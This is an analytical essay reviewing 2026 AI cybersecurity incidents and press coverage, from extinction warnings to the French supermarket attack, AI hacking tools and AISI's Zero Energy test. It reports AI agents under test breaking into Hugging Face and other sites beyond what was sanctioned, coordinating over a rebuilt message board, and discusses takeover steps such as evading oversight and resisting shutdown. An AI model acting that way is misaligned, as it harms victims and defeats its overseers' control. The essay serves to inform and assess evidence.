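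The incidents also differ in what they show about AI capability. OpenAI's agents got past a real company's protections using previously unknown flaws, which counters the criticism that models had succeeded only on undefended networks. Even so, Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them. Anthropic's three July cases depended on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so they are better evidence about ordinary security than about what the most advanced AI can do.

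### Coxon's resignation

More cases that OpenAI had not volunteered came out in early September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters had covered it. Independent researchers then found traces on other sites, which Fortune (2026) attributed to agents "seemingly built by OpenAI". The company later confirmed that its agents had uploaded material to RubyGems, a widely used code library. Researchers counted about 2,000 malicious packages, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

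On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

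Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared it with Jan Leike's nearly identical resignation post from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and a similar warning from another Anthropic researcher in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. Fortune pointed to the post's reach and the political climate as what had changed. The summer's break-ins probably also helped it spread, because they gave readers recent examples to connect with the warning. This pattern is consistent with both an availability cascade and justified alarm.

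Coxon and Hubinger had given different deadlines. "By the end of the decade" leaves about three years, and "within the next decade" runs to 2036. TechCentral.ie notes that many reports carried some version of the claim that AI could kill off humanity "within the decade", a phrase that blurs the two deadlines.

The following weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within a year a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He called for the industry to slow down, mainly through voluntary steps.

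### Behaviour, capability and forecast

September's stories often put three kinds of claim side by side, although readers would need different evidence to check each one.

Investigators checked the claim that 700 agents joined an attack by examining records of what the agents did, and another team could check it again with the same records. Claims about what a model can do, or how often it misbehaves, depend on repeated tests under stated conditions. On 28 September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A different prompt or simulation could change the result, but other testers can repeat the test.

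Hubinger's 10 per cent is a forecast rather than a test result. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) included the objection that such odds are a "gut feeling". Waiting will not settle whether the figure is right, either. Suppose a reader thinks the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent. If humanity survives, the probability that the higher figure is right falls only from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. Evidence about the steps that would have to precede extinction is more useful.

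Axios lists several of these steps, saying that AI systems would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. The Hugging Face agents gained access and planned together for days. They also rebuilt their message board after OpenAI's repairs, though OpenAI notes that their model had been in training while an earlier board existed, so it may have learned to do this then. The evidence suggests that the agents did not resist shutdown. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the attack had declined sharply.

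Amodei's forecast is easier to test because it has a deadline and concerns a capability, but he would still need to define "taking over". The events of the summer made it plausible that agents could enter thousands of badly protected servers. Controlling the whole internet while people try to remove them would be far harder.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The Nation quotes her as feeling that it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She knows the evidence better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but these are personal judgements. Nobody can measure how close an incident comes to a takeover, and her team's findings don't include the "more than halfway" estimate.

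### Critics of the coverage

Karl Bode, a technology journalist, was the harshest critic of the reporting. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he called the extinction warning "a completely unsubstantiated claim" and accused ad-funded outlets of spreading it for clicks. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he complained that the coverage relied on chief executives' comments and the "vibes" of a man who had worked at Anthropic for four months.

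Bode was right that Coxon's post contained no new test, and that much of the press treated the number of alarmed insiders as evidence. He also accepted that the new speed and scale of attacks were frightening and real. But he wrote that the companies' hacking software had done what it was programmed to do, which is hard to reconcile with agents that knew they were breaking the rules. He also said Coxon and Hubinger had claimed that software would become conscious, which their widely quoted statements didn't say. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* explains that the researchers' concern is capable systems with goals and access to powerful tools, whether or not those systems are aware of anything. The article also reports that Coxon had worked on training models for three years, including his time at OpenAI.

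Other critics objected to what the story left out. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation draws attention away from data centres, AI weapons and the wealth of technology executives. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments offer some reassurance that extinction stories don't distract readers from existing harms, but they don't show whether editors cover those harms less. September 2026 would be a good month to check whether extinction stories displaced others.

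In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball wrote that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. This resembles the accusation from April that the warnings were marketing, which Anthropic's planned stock market listing made more tempting. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* expressed the same suspicion but still argued that somebody should act on the warnings.

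The Nation replied that events had justified the alarm. It asked how a departing employee could be advertising a company he accused of gambling with people's lives, and pointed out that outsiders had uncovered many of the break-ins. This is a strong reply about the breaches, because a company that wanted publicity for dangerous models would not have kept quiet about breaches, as OpenAI did with the German wiki and Google did with Gemini. It is a weaker defence of the extinction forecasts, because the break-ins do not establish that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent.

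The Nation also cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. If the warnings were marketing, they weren't making the public like AI. The poll doesn't show why opinion changed.

Some security specialists thought the threat was serious but manageable. Dray Agha of the security firm Huntress told Live Science that the incidents were "software optimization gone wrong" and that the real danger was "human malice, supercharged by AI scale and speed". AISI advised ordinary precautions, such as checking outside code before accepting it. These precautions would have stopped several of the summer's attacks, and Anthropic thinks none of its own incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. Researchers who spoke to Axios about the Hugging Face attack doubted that better security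 would be enough as agents improve. The disagreement was partly about timing, since Agha was describing present systems and the researchers were worried about future ones.

### The White House Accord

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported on 9 September that the possibility of human extinction had become a "gut-level question" for lawmakers as well as the public. On 29 September, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters later reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

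The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the timing alone does not show that the post caused it. For example, the Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI could be mistaken for a response to Coxon because it came in the same week. According to UnHerd (2026), Sobel introduced the bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted, the day before Coxon resigned.

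An executive order issued the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the accord's name doesn't show that officials were responding to warnings about machines much smarter than people.

The accord has at least three other plausible sources. The administration chose voluntary cooperation in its June order, well before the extinction headlines. The breaches themselves gave officials a reason to act, and officials could have learned of them directly from the companies. The companies were also making their own proposals. By mid-September Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing an industry standards body, according to a report in The Information that The Nation cites. The accord's outside auditors also resemble the "embedded evaluators" that Amodei suggested in his essay.

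The coverage reached the president. Bode's second article describes Trump as deliberately mixing AI doomsday talk with more ordinary complaints about the technology, and reports that Coxon went on Fox News to say Trump could make a good deal with China. But this doesn't show that the coverage influenced the text of the accord. Drafts of the accord would be more informative. If drafts from before 8 September already contained the main commitments, the extinction coverage can at most have hastened the signing.

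## October to December 2026: reported AI attacks, their attribution and new test results

Less than two weeks after AI companies signed the White House Accord, hackers spoiled the food in hundreds of French supermarkets. On the night of 11 October they took over devices that let maintenance firms adjust refrigerators over the internet, and started long defrost cycles. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). Okezone's *Hacker Retas Pendingin Supermarket di Seluruh Prancis, Kerugian Ratusan Miliar Rupiah* (2026) reported that in some shops the hackers extended the cycle from one hour to eight so that the alarm would sound later.

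France's finance minister told parliament that the attack had affected about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French gov't says* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported that one chain, Intermarché, had lost "tens of millions of euros" in a day. In volny.centrum.cz's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony*, however, the head of Intermarché gives that sum as an estimate for the whole of France. The second version is probably right, since a French government report later put the food losses of all the chains at tens of millions.

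### How the refrigerators became an AI story

For the first week, nobody knew who was responsible. François Deruty, a former operations director at the French cybersecurity agency, told the Los Angeles Times that the attacker could be anyone from a state-backed group to a disgruntled student. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss said most of its affected equipment was too old to receive security updates, according to *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

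On 13 October the Associated Press wrote that it was unclear whether the attack had involved AI. It quoted Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who said that advances in AI had contributed to a rise in such incidents. He also thought an AI company's experiment might have caused the attack, as had happened when OpenAI breached an Australian health department website the month before. Nine days later Gary Marcus, who had called the Mythos announcement overblown in April, published a list of recent AI threats. In it he wrote that the French attack "may have been facilitated by agents" and linked to a Wikipedia article that did not mention AI agents.

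Security experts had told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices that didn't need to be on the internet. Several outlets repeated this. The Croatian broadcaster N1 said in the headline of *Koliko je ranjiva opskrba hranom* that the hackers hadn't needed advanced AI.

The same Politico article reported that Claroty, a security company, had used AI tools to reproduce flaws it had already found in Danfoss equipment, in 28 minutes for about $6. G4Food's *Securitatea alimentară depinde tot mai mult de IT, învechit* explained that this didn't show that the attackers had done the same. It does show how cheaply someone can exploit a flaw that others have already described. Claroty had published its research in August, two months before the attack, but nobody has confirmed that the hackers used those flaws.

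### Lawson's four tactics

Sean Lawson, who studies "cyber-doom" stories, used the AP and Marcus passages as a case study. In *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026), he identified four tactics that he had seen before in American debates about cybersecurity.

Conflation means treating different threats as one. Marcus's list included AI agents that access bank accounts, hacking in Japan, a Latin American "cybercartel" and deepfakes. Lawson objects that this makes the threat look bigger and also harder to deal with, because a bank and a school need different protection. Chebaro's opinion article in Arab News, *Sovereign solutions to tech problems may not be enough*, is a milder case. Chebaro admitted it was too early to know who had attacked the refrigerators, but discussed them alongside "superintelligent machines and their warped algorithms".

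Lawson uses "strategic ambiguity" to mean wording vague enough for readers to supply their own conclusion. "May have been facilitated by agents" is an example, since an attacker in 2026 may have used AI for almost anything and nobody can prove otherwise. The phrase would have been informative if Marcus had given a reason to think agents were more likely to have helped with this attack than with others.

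Appropriation means using the fear caused by one event to warn about another kind of event. Lawson calls the AP story a textbook case. That seems a little harsh, because the AP at least told readers that AI's role was unclear. But the rest of the passage was about AI, and readers would remember the connection to AI more easily than the caveat.

Lawson's last tactic, determinism, is presenting a forecast as a certainty. Chandrasekaran told people to "absolutely expect" more attacks because of AI. He may have been too confident, but the forecast was reasonable, and the evidence from the following weeks mostly supports it. Lawson's categories help show how a text persuades people, but not whether its claims are true.

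A week earlier, Lawson (2026) had made a related complaint in *The Day After 2*, responding to an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. According to Axios, the companies expected it within 6 to 12 months and were "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson thinks reporters treat such a scenario as evidence of a threat because they assume serious people wouldn't be so worried without a reason.

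The companies know things that outsiders don't, so their worry has some value as evidence. It would have more if they told the public what it was based on. Their forecast at least has a deadline, October 2027.

### France blames Iran

In November two pro-Russian groups claimed the attack, and Buzzarena's *On sait qui a piraté les congélateurs des supermarchés en France* announced that the culprits were known. Hackers can gain attention by claiming attacks that others carried out, so a claim alone is weak evidence. The French government then blamed the Shahid Kaveh unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

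Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice* lists the main evidence:

- The attackers' servers had also probed industrial equipment from another manufacturer, with techniques that investigators associated with the unit.
- The attackers had searched for exposed devices with FOFA, a scanning service that the unit was known to use.
- Investigators found traces of Persian on the servers.
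- A propaganda outlet that France links to the unit covered the attack as early as 13 October.

The shared servers are stronger evidence of Iranian involvement than the Persian text, which someone could have planted, or the scanning service, which anybody can use. Iran denied involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, and nobody had yet attributed similar attacks in ten other European countries that month.

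If France is right, the attack wasn't an AI company's runaway experiment. It is still unknown whether the Iranians had help from AI. None of the listed evidence shows whether they did, and a hacker who asks a chatbot to write a script may leave no trace of it. TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* covered the accusation without mentioning AI.

### Attacks with more evidence of AI

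The French case was a poor example of the trend, and there were better ones. For some of these, the evidence came from tools that investigators had examined, but for others it was little more than timing.

According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily average rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, and Lawson says the Japanese government suspected the use of Chinese models.

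But the regulator counted reports of breaches, not uses of AI. One flaw in a popular product or a break-in at one supplier can produce hundreds of reports at once. The jump is strong evidence that something changed in October. To show that AI was the cause, investigators would need to find the attackers' tools in a good sample of the 830 cases.

The UK's NCSC gave a more specific account on 24 November. CyberScoop reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, though "marked" doesn't specify how large the rise was. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC or its partners must have seen some of the tools or accounts to know this, which is better evidence than a rise in incidents.

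The agency added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A headline based on this statement could alarm or reassure readers, depending on which half it used.

In the first of two warnings, on 13 November, the FBI named ARTEX, a tool developed to test computer security. Enikos' *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which draws on a *Washington Post* article, explains that ARTEX connects models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to hacking software. The operator picks the target and the software works out how to attack it. According to the FBI, criminals used ARTEX to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another attack, hackers broke into a cloud backup company and used its connections to try to enter more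 than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 systems.

ARTEX's developer took it off the code-sharing site GitHub in October, after reports of criminal use. The removal did not affect copies people already had.

The second warning, on 5 December, was broader. Newsweek reported that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Targeting" covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. The October start date could also lead readers to include the attacks on French supermarkets, although nobody has shown that those attackers used AI.

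### The server that the hackers left open

Google had the most direct evidence. On 16 November its threat intelligence team described a server that hackers had accidentally left open to anyone on the internet. The server held a program called exploit_agent, stolen data and tools for guessing passwords. Entrevue's *Autonomous AI agents used to hack French sites, Google sounds the alarm* reports that the victims were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites.

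The program used software updates to find flaws in the versions they replaced. When a company publishes an update, anyone can compare the new code with the old. If the new version checks the length of a message and the old one didn't, the old version probably fails when a message is too long. Exploit_agent used several language models to make this comparison, work out the flaw, write an exploit and run it against sites that hadn't installed the update. Skilled people have long done the same by hand, but it takes them time, and website owners have relied on that delay to install the fix.

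Google knew the attackers had used AI because it had their program. The configuration file was in Russian, but Google couldn't attribute the operation to any group or state. Some of the exploits the models wrote didn't work.

Press accounts described the attack as more autonomous than Google did. The French edition of TechRadar announced the first fully autonomous AI cyberattack in its headline, *Google affirme avoir découvert la première cyberattaque entièrement autonome*, and Entrevue described a campaign with no human intervention. According to Journal de l'économie's *Un seuil important a été dépassé*, however, Google placed the current threat at the fifth of seven stages. It expected simple attacks to need almost no people within one to three months, and sophisticated attacks to become fully autonomous within three to six months. People had also built exploit_agent, and its configuration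 file included a comment on where the operator should enter access keys. "Fully autonomous" is a fair description of the steps between choosing the targets and breaking in, but not of the whole operation.

Other cases suggest this one wasn't isolated. Google confirmed that attackers had used two other AI hacking programs, CAIRN and PentAGI, against real targets, though it found that such programs currently sacrifice stealth for speed. In August, an attacker who seems to have used AI began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, four days after the flaws became public, and hit hundreds of organisations.

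In February 2026, the French cybersecurity agency wrote that it knew of no attacks on French targets that used AI. The statement described what the agency had seen in 2025. Its caution was justified at the time, but the statement was badly out of date by November, and a journalist who quoted it that autumn would have been wrong.

Juhan Lepassaar, who heads the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued in ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief* on 1 October that fears of AI agents acting independently were overstated, because people always set the goal and the limits. This describes exploit_agent and ARTEX well, since criminals had pointed both at their targets, but it fits the summer's breaches by agents under test less well. He also said that models were very good at finding flaws, quite good at exploiting them and poor at fixing them. If he is right, a faster supply of exploits is a more serious problem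 because fixes still depend on people.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

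Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. Its computers are divided into three groups, for office work, management and research, each with its own accounts and permissions. Administrators have to use a dedicated machine, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic so that an intruder can't easily read or fake it. Each model began on a computer connected to the network but had no username or password. It had to obtain the password hash of the research group's chief administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password, and an attacker can use this one to gain control of the research group's machines.

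AISI gave the models that goal without hints and, unlike in its earlier ranges, didn't plant a route for them to find. Help Net Security reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

| | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small but hardened |
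| Planted route | Yes | No |
| People or AI responding to alarms | No | No |
| Best result at the time | 3 of 10 runs, Claude Mythos Preview | 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate between about 74 and 100 per cent, if the runs were independent.

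GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Either cost would matter little to a criminal hoping for a ransom of even a few thousand dollars.

### What the test conditions change

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI reported that with the safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chance of stopping an attack could be higher or lower than the refusal rate. A 15-hour intrusion may need many forbidden answers, which gives the model many chances to refuse, but an attacker can also reword a refused request and needs only one version to work.

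Nobody was responding to alarms either. A competent security team would have had plenty of time over 15 hours to notice the intruder and disconnect it. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September onwards.

The most awkward problem with the test was an error in the router's settings. It let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Security specialists call this starting point "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the error didn't make the task easy, but the result is little evidence of how well the models would get in from outside. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test both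 starting positions in the next version.

The test assumes the attacker already has a foothold, which is realistic because many real intruders get one by tricking an employee. The test may understate what the models can do in other ways. AISI noted that a larger budget, a better harness or a person guiding the model could each improve the results, which it regards as a minimum.

### Two meanings of "hardened"

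Until then, reporters could accurately write that AI models had beaten only weakly defended networks. AISI had said this about Mythos Preview in April. Irregular assessed GPT-6 Astra in September and found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, AISI's statement was no longer a fair summary of what models could do.

Irregular's finding is harder to reconcile with AISI's because both concern GPT-6 Astra. The most likely explanation is that they used "hardened" to mean different things. At Irregular's highest level of difficulty, the model had to attack well-protected real software and hardware. In Zero Energy, it had to find a way through a network of machines. A model that can't break into secure products might still get through a network by using one badly protected connection between them.

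The December result therefore removes the caveat about weak networks, but the one about security teams remains. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

The result is also relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk, which a model can reach if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something close to that. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI thought its result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical.

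### Which story travelled further

The refrigerators seem to have received much more coverage than the test. Newspapers and broadcasters from Indonesia to the United Arab Emirates reported on them within days, and The Week's *Supermarkets present a new opportunity for hackers* (2026) drew on CNN, Al Jazeera, Reuters, Bloomberg and CNET for one short article. Coverage of the test was mainly in the security press, though Engadget, the *Hindustan Times* and the *Guardian* also reported it to general readers.

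Nobody has published a count, and a fair one would be difficult. The attack had a seven-week head start and kept producing news, with the claim by pro-Russian groups, a second wave in other countries and then the accusation against Iran. It was also newsworthy largely without the AI angle. AISI could offer reporters a password hash, while the Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* opens with a supermarket manager in Normandy who found his freezers at 40°C and threw out €3,000 worth of food.

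Some accounts of the test made the model look stronger and others made it look weaker. Engadget put "in five hours" in its headline, which was the time of the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs and about a third of the median, though the article gave the median further down. Mathur described Zero Energy as a simulation of "a small, weakly defended company network", which was AISI's description of the April range. Readers who remembered only that phrase would have missed the main reason the result was news.

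Engadget also suggested that people might be wondering whether AI attacks, "or even rogue AI", linked recent hacks and outages. This is close to what Lawson calls strategic ambiguity. The article attributed an outage at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to an "AI-powered hack" without explaining how anyone had established AI's role.

Infosecurity Magazine gave its readers more practical help. It reported the result alongside the April test, included the main caveats and listed Haigh's advice, such as taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there and fixing flaws within hours rather than days. The first measure would have protected many of the French refrigerators. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new.

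### A weakness in cryptography, with the details withheld

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect payments, passwords and messages on the internet. They didn't name the methods or disclose their techniques. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

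Outsiders were therefore in much the same position as in April, when Anthropic announced thousands of flaws that hardly anybody could inspect. This time, however, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which had no commercial interest in the claim, quickly supported it. The Record reported that the agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods now in use. It too saw no immediate threat.

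That is good reason to believe the weaknesses exist, but it doesn't show how serious they are, and weaknesses vary enormously in severity. Suppose breaking a code should take 2^128 steps. A discovery that cuts this to 2^120 makes an attack 256 times easier, and cryptographers would call it a serious result. But a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 42 billion years. If the discovery cut the number to 2^60, the same computer would need about one second.

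The actions of the companies and governments are a better guide to how serious the weaknesses are than the word itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. On 2 December, three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. These steps are expensive, so the weaknesses are unlikely to be trivial. A deadline some months away also suggests that the people who know the details don't expect an immediate disaster.

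Press coverage of the companies' statement can't explain the agency's advice, because the companies told the US government before they told the public. Private briefings are the more likely explanation, as they were for Mythos Preview in April.

The price of Bitcoin, whose security depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement. The fall reflected traders' fears and isn't evidence of what the models had found. The *Financial Times* reported that the research hadn't broken RSA-2048, a standard that banks and websites use widely. What is public so far supports the headline "AI finds weaknesses in internet cryptography" but not "AI breaks internet encryption", though nobody outside a small group could say how far the second is from the truth.

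### Anthropic pauses

Anthropic had already announced a slowdown of its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei described three measures that are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.
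- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. Anthropic probably already knew about its cryptographic discovery, since the public statement followed five days later, but a laboratory discovery isn't an incident in the usual sense. Coverage of AISI's test can't have caused the delay, because Amodei announced it the day before AISI published the result.

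The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A small effect is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work and its rivals carry on. The exact figure depends on assumptions about how AI research speeds up, which nobody can check yet.

Even if the estimate is right, it covers only one possible benefit of the first measure. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile if it stopped someone from stealing the next model, whether or not it delayed anything elsewhere.

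Amodei attributed the pause on releases to the state of the filters. Their importance had become clear in the summer, when a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to an export order within days. If the filters improve, the public will eventually get a safer product. In the meantime, attackers can use open models, resold accounts and tools like ARTEX, while defenders outside Anthropic's approved programmes have to wait for a model that might help them.

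The pause is somewhat better evidence than the April warning that Anthropic means what it says, because a pause can send customers to OpenAI or Google. People who thought the warning was marketing could say the same of the pause, since it also implies that the company's models are too powerful for ordinary customers. How much business Anthropic loses depends on how long the pause lasts, and Anthropic itself will judge when the condition "until the filters improve" has been met. A published threshold, such as a jailbreak rate that AISI or another outside tester could measure, would let other people judge it too.
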